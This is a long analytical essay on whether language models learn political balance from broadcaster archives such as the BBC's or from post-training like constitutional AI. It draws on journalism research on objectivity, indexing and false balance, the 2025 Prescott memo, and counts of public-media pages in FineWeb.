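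Neither benchmark measures balance on contested topics. A model could avoid every stereotype in BBQ and still give only one side of the immigration debate. TruthfulQA mostly rewards a model for rejecting popular errors, and presenting two sides of such errors would often be a mistake. By contrast, *NewsBench* (2026) includes a neutrality test that sorts prompts into types such as factual, loaded and normative, and applies different editorial standards to each.

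The team also found, incidentally, that even before fine-tuning, the rewritten answers were more predictable to both models when they fitted the AI Principles than when they went against them. For Llama, perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was 9.4 on the answers that fitted the principles and 10.0 on those that went against them. For Mistral, the figures were 9.1 and 10.5. The team took this as a sign that the models' original training might already have achieved something similar to what they were aiming for. If a model has already learned from general web text most of what an archive could teach it, the archive has less to add. But the difference could also arise because GPT-4-turbo may write less natural prose when asked to break a set of principles.

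### The ABC's later work

*ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to *ABC Align*, deals more directly with impartiality but relies less on the archive. The team used nine principles from the ABC's editorial policies, including due impartiality and not unduly favouring one perspective, to train the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Each training prompt contained one principle and a reasoning task. The model received a reward for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format, and a smaller one when its text matched the principle in the prompt better than it matched two other principles. The team took the tasks from a general reasoning dataset instead of an editorial collection so that the model couldn't succeed by repeating words shared by the principles and the tasks.

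The score on TruthfulQA rose from 38% to 50%, and the score on difficult science questions rose from 14% to 21%. A second run used the same nine ABC principles with a different set of machine-written opposites, and its TruthfulQA score fell to 24%. It is therefore hard to credit the principles with the improvement. TruthfulQA also accepts some refusals as correct. The better model was marked correct for replying that it had no comment when asked what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. *ENIGMA* did not test political questions or contested topics.

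In its daily work, the ABC also uses its archive through a staff tool, ABC Assist, which searches the archive and passes what it finds to a language model that writes the answer. The ABC's Cronan told IBC, a broadcasting trade outlet, that the aim was a model that would write back "as another journalist", consistent with the ABC's editorial standards. In July 2026 the ABC chose Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic, as its main AI platform, according to ABU's *ABC Expands AI Adoption with New Editorial Safeguards* (2026). A search tool partly avoids the problem of format because the model is given the ABC's reports when it answers, but this doesn't help someone who asks the same model about immigration without the tool.

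## The case that balance is set by training after pretraining

Suppose someone asks Claude about immigration when it can't use the ABC's search tool. People who think balance comes from post-training expect the answer to depend mainly on Anthropic's written principles and graded examples. They see an archive as a source of facts and prose style. A base model may learn from BBC reports what net migration is and how a correspondent introduces a statistic, but they think it becomes even-handed with users only when a developer defines an even-handed answer and rewards the model for giving one.

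Post-training has an advantage because it uses the kinds of questions that users ask, so the habit of balance doesn't have to carry over from news reports to conversations. A developer can also show the model bad answers next to good ones, whereas an archive contains only approved articles. If research settles a question, the developer can change the rule for answering it.

### What a thousand examples can do

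In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues made an influential early argument that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use when it answers people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference learning or reinforcement learning. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The ABC team later drew one of its control datasets from *LIMA*'s training examples.

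The experiment is mainly of historical interest, because developers now use much larger post-training programmes. Zhou and colleagues also measured general helpfulness, not political balance.

Either side can use the hypothesis. If 1,000 examples can turn a text predictor into a usable assistant, a modest number of balanced answers might make it balanced, whatever its pretraining data. But if later training only selects from what a model can already do, the model must have learned to write balanced accounts during pretraining, and supporters of archives can say that archives teach this. That argument is weaker if ordinary web data, such as Wikipedia, textbooks and newspaper explainers, already contains enough balanced writing.

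### Constitutional training, step by step

Writing thousands of example answers by hand is slow. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model produce much of the training material, guided by a short list of written principles. Their principles mostly concerned harm, but a developer could use the same procedure for balance.

Suppose the principle is "On contested public questions, present the main views fairly, and state settled facts as settled." For the question of whether Britain should cut immigration, the procedure would run as follows:

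1. The model writes a draft. It recommends a cut, cites pressure on housing, and leaves out the case against.
2. The developer gives the model its draft and the principle, and asks for a critique. The model notes that the draft takes a side and omits the arguments of employers, hospitals and universities.
3. The model revises the draft. The new version gives the official migration figures, sets out the main arguments on each side, and separates the disputes about evidence from those about values.
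4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the question and the revised answer, without the draft or the critique. The model learns to give the better answer straight away.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many questions. A judge model reads each pair with the principle and estimates which answer fits it better.
6. These judgments train a preference model, which can give any answer a score. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

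Bai and colleagues repeated the critique and revision several times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. They used the judge model only for harmlessness and kept human judgments for helpfulness.

A short calculation shows how much the last step could change a model's balance. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the preference model predicts that the judge will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^−*d*). A judge that picks the two-sided answer 90% of the time implies a gap of about 2.2 points. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with a weight β, for moving far from the starting model. This calculation assumes that every answer is either two-sided or one-sided, and that all answers of the same type get the same score. Training that reaches its optimum then multiplies the odds of a two-sided answer by e^(*d*/β). With a 2.2-point gap, the odds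 rise 81-fold if β is 0.5 and triple if β is 2.

In the earlier worked example about archives, the chance of an opposing view was 25% or 45%, depending on how heavily the model weighted broadcaster-style text. The table starts from those figures and adds a model that almost never gives a two-sided answer.

| Two-sided answers before reinforcement learning | After strong training (β = 0.5) | After weak training (β = 2) |
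|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 96.4% | 50.0% |
| 45% | 98.5% | 71.1% |

Strong training reduces a 20-point difference between the two models to about two points, as people who credit post-training would expect, but weak training leaves the difference about as large as before. If two-sided answers are extremely rare at the start, even strong training leaves them uncommon, although fine-tuning on revised answers in step 4 could first make them more common.

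### How good the judge is

The 90% figure depends on a judge that can recognise balance. The model that writes the critiques needs the same ability, and much of what it needs to know comes from pretraining. If it has never learned that many British universities rely on overseas students' fees, it can't notice that a draft on immigration omits this. Knowledge is therefore harder to separate from a norm of balance than the case for post-training implies.

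The models in the earlier Wikipedia study classified only 64% of edits correctly. If a judge were that accurate, the score gap would be about 0.58, and even with a β of 0.5, the odds of a two-sided answer would roughly triple instead of rising 81-fold. This is probably too pessimistic for current systems, because the study dates from 2024 and a single loaded word in an encyclopedia article is harder to spot than an answer that omits one side. But a judge could still miss subtler failures, such as giving the weakest version of an opposing argument.

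### The BBC's in-house model

The BBC uses constitutional training together with its own text. *Accuracy, trust, and style* (Cooper, 2025) describes a model from the BBC's research and development department. The department took open-source and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and fine-tuned them on BBC data. It combined instruction tuning, which means training on example answers, with "constitutional alignment" and preference learning, so that the BBC's editorial guidelines could directly shape the output. So Peter Archer seems to have meant more than fluency in house style when he referred to constitutional AI.

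If this model turned out to be balanced, it would be hard to say why. The balance might have come from the BBC data or the guidelines, or the company that released the original model might have trained it to be even-handed before the BBC downloaded it. Cooper does not compare versions with and without each component, and the department had a practical reason to combine them, since it was building a newsroom tool.

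The model's tasks also make balance hard to observe. It rewrites stories, drafts headlines, adds tags and writes summaries, so it usually starts from a journalist's text. It could still lose the balance in that text, for example by keeping a minister's claim that a boiler ban will save £200 a year and cutting the rival estimate. For the tool that puts local reports into house style, independent assessors checked the parts of 2,400 AI-generated sentences against the source. That would catch an invented quotation, but a summary that left out one side could pass if every sentence was accurate. The team's other measures covered flow, structure, tone and clarity.

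Cooper adds that the trained model can assess other AI systems' output for editorial compliance. If it does this well, it could act as the judge in someone else's constitutional training. The BBC's standards could then influence an assistant that was never trained on the BBC's archive.

### Putting editors' judgment into words

A developer can train on written guidelines only if they capture what editors actually do, and editors often find this hard to explain. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia on a chatbot that answers questions from its articles. At a workshop in late 2025, four senior editors discussed their worries about unreliable sources and unsuitable tone. They had a sense of what the chatbot should sound like but could not yet describe it precisely enough to build it into the system.

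The second workshop, in spring 2026, started from actual editing. Four editors, three of them from the first workshop, each chose three of the prototype's answers to correct. One found that an answer about a form of neurodivergence was true but lacked the context readers needed to avoid reinforcing existing prejudice. The researchers also showed the group four answers that Claude had written in deliberately provocative styles, including one written like a social media post with emojis. The editors immediately disliked them, and in explaining why, they stated limits they had not managed to put into words before, such as never making assumptions about the reader.

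The group ended with five values and twelve rules. The values include a neutral and measured tone, and one rule is to avoid normative or emotional judgments. None of the rules requires the system to present opposing views. An answer could follow all of them and still give only the case for lower immigration, in calm and impersonal prose. A developer who wanted a balance norm would also have to get editors to correct the system's answers to contested questions, and write rules from those corrections.

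The prototype took its content from the encyclopedia's articles and picked up their formal tone, but it made mistakes that the editors noticed at once. This gives some support to the view that finished text conveys style more easily than judgment. It is weak evidence about training, though, because the prototype looked up the articles when it answered, and Enni and colleagues applied the new rules mainly through instructions and limits on the output's format, without retraining the model.

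The editors' corrections could also serve as preference data, because each one pairs a poor answer with a better one. Without an agreed standard, preference data may reflect only each rater's opinions. Enni and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. If a developer asks raters only for the more helpful answer on immigration, many may choose the one they agree with. A written standard reduces this problem, but someone has to control it. At the encyclopedia, management could overrule the editors' version.

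### OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and issued the current edition on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear. The exception for user requests makes this looser than the British rule for news presenters, which has no such exception. The model must also judge whether a user is asking it to take a side, since "Should Britain cut immigration?" could be a request for a verdict or an overview.

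OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that dealt with false or unsupported premises. These premises matter to the part of the balance norm that concerns settled facts. If a user asks why the government stopped issuing visas last year when it did not, the model should correct the mistake before discussing the policy.

Many of these rules are defaults. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) used political debate as an example to explain why it writes defaults. It thought that leaving a model to work out from general principles how to stay neutral while helping a user explore ideas would be impractical and make the model less predictable. Developers can remove or adapt such defaults, so a campaign group might build a one-sided assistant on a model that is even-handed in ChatGPT. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model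 Spec* that the system for deciding whose instructions take priority is basically the same in the new edition.

Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If the political examples have the same flaw, the rules will help least on the questions where people disagree most about what counts as balanced. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

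Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes it as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but accepts that Claude may not always live up to it. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. These uses correspond to the two halves of constitutional training, revised answers and preference judgments.

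Anthropic also gives Claude a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that the prompt told Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to use neutral terms. When a user asks for an opposing view, Claude should be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing the view well enough that its supporters would accept the description as their own. The company had also trained Claude not to imply that one ideology is superior. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) stated the aim of giving people who ask about politics comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses.

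A system prompt can change an assistant's answers without further training. If Claude answers a question about immigration fairly in Anthropic's app, the system prompt may be part of the reason. To show that post-training produced the balance, researchers would have to test the model without that prompt.

Rules about taking sides also apply directly to only a small part of what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions such as where a candidate stood on an issue. To answer, Claude has to choose which of the candidate's statements to include and how to describe them. Even if it is told to use neutral terms,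 it still has to decide whether "undocumented" or "illegal" is the neutral word for a migrant without papers.

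## The case that archives pass on a broadcaster's viewpoint

Newsrooms have to choose between "undocumented" and "illegal" when describing some immigrants. Once a style guide picks a word, reporters use it in thousands of articles, and a model trained on those articles would probably learn the word along with their even tone. Many scholars of journalism think such choices go well beyond vocabulary, since editors also decide whom to quote and which questions to treat as having two sides. These decisions are hard to see in a single report, but over a large archive they form a pattern that a model can learn through next-word training.

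An archive could make a model more even-handed on questions that editors treat as open, while also teaching it the editors' view of which questions are open.

The theory behind this argument comes from American research on newspapers and network television, published between 1972 and 1990. Later studies of the BBC are relevant to parts of the theory, but their results are mixed.

### Objectivity as a defensive routine

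Tuchman (1972), in *A objectividade como ritual estratégico*, the Portuguese edition of an American essay, concluded after two years of research that when newspaper reporters call a story objective, they mean they followed certain procedures. Reporters work against deadlines, fear libel suits and reprimands from their editors, and cannot check much of what politicians tell them. But they can quote both sides, add supporting facts, put other people's opinions in quotation marks and begin with the most important information. If someone complains, they can point to these features in the story. Tuchman calls the procedures a ritual, meaning a routine that has little bearing on the goal it supposedly serves.

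Tuchman gives the example of a senator who says that the United States is behind the Soviet Union in developing a type of missile. A reporter can't verify this before the paper goes to press, but can report that the senator said it and that the defence secretary denies it. A committee chairman, the leader of a peace group and a presidential spokesman then make claims of their own. The paper has now printed five unverified claims, and readers still don't know whether the senator was right.

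Reporters can also use the procedures to express an opinion. One reporter in the study sympathised with a rally against the military draft, but the editors did not. The reporter built the story out of quoted phrases from the speeches, using only those the reporter agreed with, and the editors praised it.

Quotation marks don't help journalists decide what counts as a fact. Tuchman found that they relied instead on "news judgement", which largely meant what they and their colleagues took to be common sense. During the 1968 primaries, an editor cut a columnist's statement that President Johnson was getting scared in New Hampshire. The editor reasoned that a president who controls his party does not fear a little-known senator, but Johnson withdrew from the race that March.

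This research shows that a story can follow every procedure and still be slanted, but not how often that happens or which side benefits. The procedures have some value even when reporters use them defensively, because a reporter who must quote the defence secretary includes a denial that a campaign website would have left out.

### The limits of acceptable debate

Daniel Hallin's *The Uncensored War* (1986) is about American coverage of the Vietnam War. According to a Los Angeles Times review of the book, Hallin analysed the New York Times from 1961 to 1965 and a sample of the television networks' evening news from August 1965 to January 1973. The television sample is especially relevant because the fairness doctrine was in force throughout those years.

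Hallin divided political subjects into three spheres, which Rosen (2009) explains by quoting Hallin's book. The sphere of legitimate controversy includes election contests and legislative debates, and journalists try to be neutral and balanced when covering them. The sphere of consensus contains the things on which everyone supposedly agrees, so journalists "do not feel compelled either to present opposing views" or to stay disinterested. The sphere of deviance contains views that journalists and the political mainstream consider unworthy of a hearing, and journalists ignore them or present them as unacceptable.

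Balance rules therefore apply fully in only one of the three regions. Rosen argues that journalists decide which subjects belong there without noticing that they are doing so, and that subjects move between regions unannounced. He thinks, for example, that before the Iraq War the American press wrongly treated the case for war as a matter of consensus.

The theory is hard to test, because any critic can say that a neglected view deserved a hearing. Some exclusions are also right, since the balance norm requires editors to distinguish open questions from settled ones. The dispute is about who decides which questions are settled, and on what grounds. A model learns something useful from editors' decisions if they are based on evidence, but if they are based on what respectable people currently think, it learns the outlook of a particular profession at a particular time.

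### News that follows the politicians

Bennett's *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990) proposes a more testable hypothesis, that journalists "index" the range of views in the news to the range that prominent politicians are expressing. If so, the news contains a real debate when powerful politicians disagree, but that debate disappears when they stop disagreeing, whatever the public thinks.

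To test this, Bennett used the New York Times's coverage of American aid to the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. President Reagan wanted to fund them, but for about three years the House of Representatives largely refused to pay for military aid. In the spring of 1986 the White House ran a campaign that portrayed its opponents as soft on communism. The House then relented, and Congress approved $100 million. Public opinion did not shift in the same way, and opposition to the policy averaged almost 60% in Harris polls. The Times had a liberal reputation and opposed the policy at first, so there was good reason to expect it to remain critical.

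Two coders read the summaries of 2,148 news articles and opinion pieces from January 1983 to October 1986. For each opinion on contra policy, they recorded who held it and whether it supported the policy. The news articles contained 889 such opinions. Of these, 604 (68%) came from American officials and government bodies, and 139 came from Americans outside government. Only 30 of those 139 were references to opinion polls.

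In the weeks around the crucial House vote, opposition from Congress fell to 5% of all opinions in the news, from an average of 19% in the period before. At the same time, opposition in the paper's editorials and opinion columns dropped to the bottom of its earlier range. Across all 17 periods in Bennett's study, the correlation between congressional opposition and opposition on the opinion pages was 0.76.

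That figure probably overstates the link. It compares two shares of the same total, so a burst of statements from the White House would lower both even if no editor was following Congress. A second measure, which subtracted supporting opinion pieces from opposing ones, is less prone to this problem and gave a correlation of 0.63. The study also covers only one newspaper and one issue. Bennett expected indexing to be most consistent in areas such as foreign affairs and military decisions, so the study does not show that newspapers would follow politicians as closely on abortion.

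Hallin reached a compatible conclusion about Vietnam in the interview *The Media and War*, saying that the American media followed opinion on the war more than they led it.

### Whose voices the BBC uses

In 2007 a report for the BBC Trust, which then governed the BBC, recommended that the corporation stop treating impartiality as a seesaw with two ends and think of it as a wagon wheel with many spokes. The Trust later commissioned Cardiff University to examine whether coverage had changed. According to openDemocracy, the researchers compared one month of 2007 with one month of 2012 and looked closely at immigration, religion and Britain's relationship with the European Union.

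In *Rethinking balance and impartiality in journalism?*, Wahl-Jorgensen, Berry and colleagues (2017) analysed who appeared as a source in this coverage on radio, television and online. They concluded that the BBC practised impartiality mainly by setting the Conservative position against the Labour one, despite its commitment to a broader range of opinion. As a result, the coverage focused on conflict between parties at the expense of context.

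In *Hard Evidence*, Berry, one of the researchers, reports that party politicians made up 49% of source appearances on the three subjects in 2007 and 55% in 2012. The government appeared more often than the opposition in both years, but by different margins. In the 2007 sample, the Labour prime minister, Gordon Brown, appeared 47 times and the Conservative leader, David Cameron, 26 times. In 2012, Cameron, by then prime minister, appeared 53 times and Labour's Ed Miliband 15 times.

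The BBC Trust read the research more favourably. It called the breadth of opinion in BBC output "remarkable and impressive", noted a slight increase between the two years, and pointed out that most people in its audience research felt they heard their own views on the BBC. The disagreement may partly be about what to count. A broadcaster can air a wide range of opinions over a year while giving most of its time to two of them. Frequency matters more than range for training a model, because a view that appears in one report in a hundred has little effect on what the model predicts in the other ninety-nine.

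Other critics attacked the research from the opposite direction. Civitas' *BBC impartiality review was compromised by personal connections* objected that Cardiff's journalism school employed former BBC executives, and that Wahl-Jorgensen had recently done paid work for the European Commission. These connections are a reason for someone else to repeat the count, but they don't show that it was wrong. Civitas also complained that the programmes came from only two periods. This objection is stronger, because a month can be unusual, and a single dispute about Europe could fill it with party politicians.

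The 2016 referendum on EU membership was a different test, because the two sides did not match the two main parties. Cushion and Lewis (2017), in *Impartiality, statistical tit-for-tats and the construction of balance*, examined the main television news bulletins during the campaign. They found that the bulletins balanced the Leave and Remain campaigns fairly closely, but that Conservative politicians were prominent on both sides. Reporters often repeated the campaigns' rival statistics without explaining which were better founded.

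Something similar happened in the 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The Institute of Welsh Affairs' *How will broadcasters report the 2026 Senedd election campaign?* (2026) explains that broadcasters now divide airtime between parties according to factors such as seats, past votes and recent polls. According to Shipton's *How impartial was news coverage of the Senedd election campaign?*, a Cardiff team examined 509 news items from the campaign and found that six parties received broadly similar amounts of coverage. But the broadcasters did not consistently challenge the parties' claims. Cardiff University's *Rules on broadcast impartiality need rethinking in an age of multi-party politics* (2026) reports that 49% of the relevant television items contained no scrutiny of policy or campaigning, 22% contained brief scrutiny and 29% contained substantial scrutiny. The researchers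 think the rules on balancing the parties were part of the reason.

Six parties is a much wider range than two, so the earlier finding about Labour and the Conservatives may not describe recent coverage. But the range widened after voters and politicians had split into more parties, as Bennett's hypothesis would predict. An archive covering several decades would contain both patterns, with far more text from the years of two-party politics.

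Discussion programmes may have a narrower range than news. Matt Walsh of Cardiff University studied the BBC's *Question Time*, in which a panel answers questions from an audience. Walsh accepts that a broadcaster can achieve impartiality over time, but told The Media Leader that the evidence did not show *Question Time* doing so. A developer could not fix this by combining episodes, because the same guests would be missing from all of them.

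### False balance on climate change

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) is the standard demonstration that balanced coverage can mislead. Boykoff and Boykoff analysed 636 articles about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. Scientists were far less divided than this coverage suggested.

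These American newspapers had no legal duty of impartiality, so the figures show that journalists produce false balance even without one. For the same reason, the figures can't be used as estimates for the BBC.

In 2011 the BBC Trust published the geneticist Steve Jones's review of the BBC's science coverage, supported by a content analysis from Imperial College London. Jones thought the coverage was generally of high quality, but found that the BBC sometimes applied its impartiality guidelines too rigidly and gave undue attention to marginal opinion, including on climate change. The BBC responded by training its staff.

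The training did not end the problem. In 2017 BBC radio's *Today* programme let Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor, make false claims about climate change without a proper challenge, and Ofcom ruled in 2018 that this broke the accuracy rules. Later that year the BBC sent its journalists a briefing, which the website Carbon Brief published. In it, the BBC acknowledged that it got its coverage of climate change wrong "too often" and told staff that they did not need an outright denier for balance.

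When a broadcaster reviews its own output and changes its practice, as its defenders say it does, the earlier reports still remain in the archive without the briefing that explains what was wrong with them.

### Unexamined assumptions about the economy

Michael Blastland and Andrew Dilnot later reviewed BBC coverage of taxes, public spending, government borrowing and debt. They completed the review in 2022, and the BBC published it in January 2023. They found no systematic political bias, but were concerned by how many journalists lacked confidence in basic economics and relied on unexamined assumptions. Some seemed to feel that government debt was simply bad, and did not realise that economists disagree about when it matters and how much.

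This looks like an example of Hallin's sphere of consensus. The journalists were probably not trying to help anyone, and their assumptions did not all favour one party. But a reporter who assumes that debt must fall will ask a minister how the government plans to reduce it, not whether it should. An archive of thousands of interviews could contain the first question many times and the second hardly at all.

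A model's answer about public debt might then present the arguments for tax rises and for spending cuts fairly but never mention that some economists would accept more borrowing. A reader who had not heard that argument would have no reason to notice the omission.

### Evidence in the BBC's favour

The finding of no systematic party bias is important for the archive's defenders because it comes from reviewers who were willing to criticise the BBC. The BBC's reputation also supports their case. The think tank Demos wrote in evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2026 that the BBC was the most trusted source of news in Britain and the one most likely to be trusted by both Labour and Conservative voters. Comparable American figures showed low trust and a deep split between Republicans and Democrats, so a collection of text that both sides trust would be hard to assemble there.

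These survey data are from 2023, before the BBC's most damaging recent dispute about bias. Trust is also indirect evidence about the text. People may trust the BBC because its reports are fair, because they grew up with it, or because it shares assumptions that Labour and Conservative voters both hold. Comparing these two groups cannot reveal a view that both parties neglect.

### The Prescott memo

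The academic studies mostly describe coverage that keeps close to the political establishment, but the accusation that caused the BBC most trouble was that its coverage leans left. Michael Prescott, a former external adviser on the BBC's editorial standards, made this accusation in a memo to the corporation, and the Daily Telegraph published its contents between 3 and 6 November 2025, according to DW's *It's Trump vs. the press, again, with new threat to BBC* (2025).

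Prescott criticised the BBC's reporting on the war between Israel and Hamas and on transgender issues (Reuters, *What are the key claims made in the leaked internal BBC memo?*, 2025). His best-known criticism concerned an edition of the current affairs programme *Panorama* about Donald Trump, which had joined parts of Trump's speech of 6 January 2021 that were more than 50 minutes apart. The edit made Trump seem to tell supporters, in a single statement, to walk to the Capitol and fight.

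On 9 November the director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned. The next day the BBC's chairman, Samir Shah, apologised for an "error of judgment" in the editing of the speech, according to *2025 BBC editorial bias allegations*, an encyclopedia article. Shah rejected the wider criticism and said Prescott's examples did not give a full picture of what the BBC had discussed and done. Trump threatened to sue and did so in December.

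Some people inside the BBC agreed with Prescott. A BBC News journalist who had earlier complained of one-sided pandemic coverage wrote in The Spectator Australia (2025) that the memo showed those experiences were part of a much larger problem.

Others questioned the memo's evidence and origins. Byline Times' *The Pro-Trump Bias of the 'Neutral' Sources* (2025) reported that the BBC had not commissioned the memo and that it relied on highly partisan right-wing organisations. Byline Times is also a campaigning outlet, so its description of others as partisan deserves some caution. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote about the politics behind the affair and about Robbie Gibb, a BBC board member who had advised on the launch of GB News. Cushion (2025), in *BBC bias?*, argued that the memo fell well short of the standards of impartiality it demanded. Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality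 problems than its coverage of Trump* (2025) accepted that the BBC had made mistakes but thought its governance was the greater concern.

Prescott's position was milder than many of the headlines. On 24 November Prescott told MPs that the BBC was not institutionally biased (Roberts, 2025, *Institutional bias at BBC denied by author*). The memo had described "serious and systemic problems", and Prescott told the committee that Davie had a "blind spot" about editorial failings (Paul and Moore, *Tim Davie had 'blind spot' on editorial failings*). A newsroom can fail repeatedly on particular subjects without favouring one side across its output.

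The argument over coverage of Israel and Gaza was still unsettled at the end of 2026. On 2 December, the BBC moved ahead with a long-delayed independent review, Katz (2026) reported in *BBC Moves Forward With Long-Delayed Review of Israel-Gaza Coverage*. The BBC's board commissioned the review and chose Jonathan Stephens, a former senior civil servant in the culture department and the Northern Ireland Office, to lead it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *BBC to hold independent review of Israeli-Palestinian conflict coverage*.

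A list of failures is less useful than a failure rate to someone deciding whether to train on the archive. Prescott's examples could be typical of BBC coverage of those subjects, or they could be the worst items from many thousands, and only a systematic sample would show which. The *Panorama* case does show one way an error can become harder to detect in training data. A viewer might notice a change of picture or a jump in the sound where the editors joined the clips, but an ordinary transcript would run Trump's words together as a continuous quotation, with no sign that anything was missing.

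### What these findings predict about a model

Each finding suggests something a model might do more often after training on the archive, if it learns the pattern and keeps it when answering users.

| Finding about the coverage | Prediction for the model |
|---|---|
| Reporters can follow the procedures of objectivity and still slant a story (Tuchman) | More attribution and paired quotations, with no guarantee of a fairer choice of facts |
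| Balance applies only to questions that journalists consider open (Hallin) | Two-sided answers on party disputes, one-sided answers on matters the newsroom took for granted |
| The range of views follows the politicians (Bennett) | Fewer objections to a policy that the main parties support, even if much of the public opposes it |
| Politicians supply about half the sources on some subjects (Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues) | Answers that describe an issue as a contest between parties |
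| Election reports often leave claims unchallenged (Cardiff University) | Rival figures side by side, with little help in judging them |
| Older climate reports gave sceptics too much weight (Jones) | Some false balance on settled science, especially in response to prompts that resemble older reports |
| Some journalists assumed that public debt is bad (Blastland and Dilnot) | The same assumption as background in answers about taxes and spending |
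| Coverage of some subjects leans left (Prescott, if the examples are typical) | A viewpoint lean on those subjects, with little change on others |

Several of these effects would not appear in a test of left–right lean. Suppose the government supports the ban on new gas boilers and the main opposition party opposes it. A third group, 30% of the public, thinks the ban should go ahead only if the state pays for every replacement, but no large party agrees. In the archive, 45% of the opinions on the ban support the government, 45% the opposition and 10% the third group.

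If a model draws each of the two opinions in an answer at random in these proportions, the third group's view will appear in 19% of answers (1 − 0.9²). If the model drew them in proportion to public support, that view would appear in 51% (1 − 0.7²). In both cases, the model could give the two parties equal space, and its average lean between them would be zero.

The omission might come from newspapers rather than the BBC's archive. Newspapers also quote politicians heavily, so a model trained on millions of newspaper articles may leave out the third view, that the state should pay, before it sees any of the BBC's text. The archive would then add little to the problem, and its phone-ins might slightly reduce it by including callers who hold that view.

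## How much broadcaster text reaches language models

Leading developers rarely publish lists of their training data, so the best evidence of how much broadcaster text reaches language models comes from open collections of web pages that researchers and smaller developers use. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two of these collections for state and public media.

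### Counting the pages

FineWeb contains more than 15 trillion tokens of English text from 2013 to 2025, and FineWeb-2 covers other languages up to 2024. Both collections come from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web. Li and colleagues took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a global database of state and public media. They used a language model to suggest a web address for each channel, station and newspaper, checked the addresses by hand, and extracted every page from a matching site. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million pages from 136 countries.

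State Media Monitor gives each outlet one of seven labels based on its funding, ownership and editorial control. Li and colleagues grouped these labels into two categories. They counted outlets as "controlled" if they were labelled state controlled, captured public or captured private, and as "independent" if they had editorial freedom, whether or not the state funded or managed them.

"Independent" here means free of government control, so an outlet can qualify without an impartiality code. South Korea's Yonhap news agency gets the same label as a public broadcaster with a strict code. The method also matches whole websites, so the British pages may include recipes and football reports as well as political news.

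English FineWeb has 6.67 million pages from Australian outlets, 6.35 million from British outlets, 4.98 million from Canadian outlets and 2.65 million from Irish outlets, all of them independent. It also has 8.26 million pages from Russian outlets, all of them controlled. The crawls total roughly 26 billion English pages, so about one page in 4,000 is from a British outlet on the list. If the British pages are of average length, they contain a little under 4 billion tokens.

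Many of these pages are copies. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on text with both kinds removed performed worse. An article that stayed online for years can therefore appear many times. Counting each web address once cuts the English part of WorldStateMedia from 79 million pages to 21 million. If the British text follows the same pattern, it would shrink to about a billion tokens. A model trained on FineWeb processes every copy, but four copies of one report on immigration offer less variety than four different reports.

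The count also misses BBC journalism on other sites, such as local newspapers' websites, because their addresses would not match the BBC's. The BBC's director-general, Matt Brittin, told a House of Lords committee in July 2026 that the BBC-funded Local Democracy Reporting Service had produced more than half a million stories for about 1,000 local media organisations (Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)).

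### Why the share fell

State and public media made up 0.36% of English pages in the earliest crawl, from 2013, and 0.19% in the latest, from 2025. Over the same period, controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% to 93%. Independent outlets therefore fell from about 0.22% of all English pages to about 0.01%.

Li and colleagues found two main reasons why the mix changed. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. Later, many publishers blocked web crawlers, and pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues date this second shift to late 2024, but their figures for individual crawls suggest it began earlier, since controlled outlets' share of the pages rose from about 66% in mid-2023 to about 80% a year later. The Verge (2023)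 reported in October that the BBC had blocked the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl, as had CNN, the New York Times and Reuters.

The percentages depend partly on when State Media Monitor assigned its labels, because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. State Media Monitor classified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, as independent until 2025, when it reclassified the agency as controlled. The agency's pages from 2013 therefore count as controlled too. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%, so relabelling explains only a small part of the trend.

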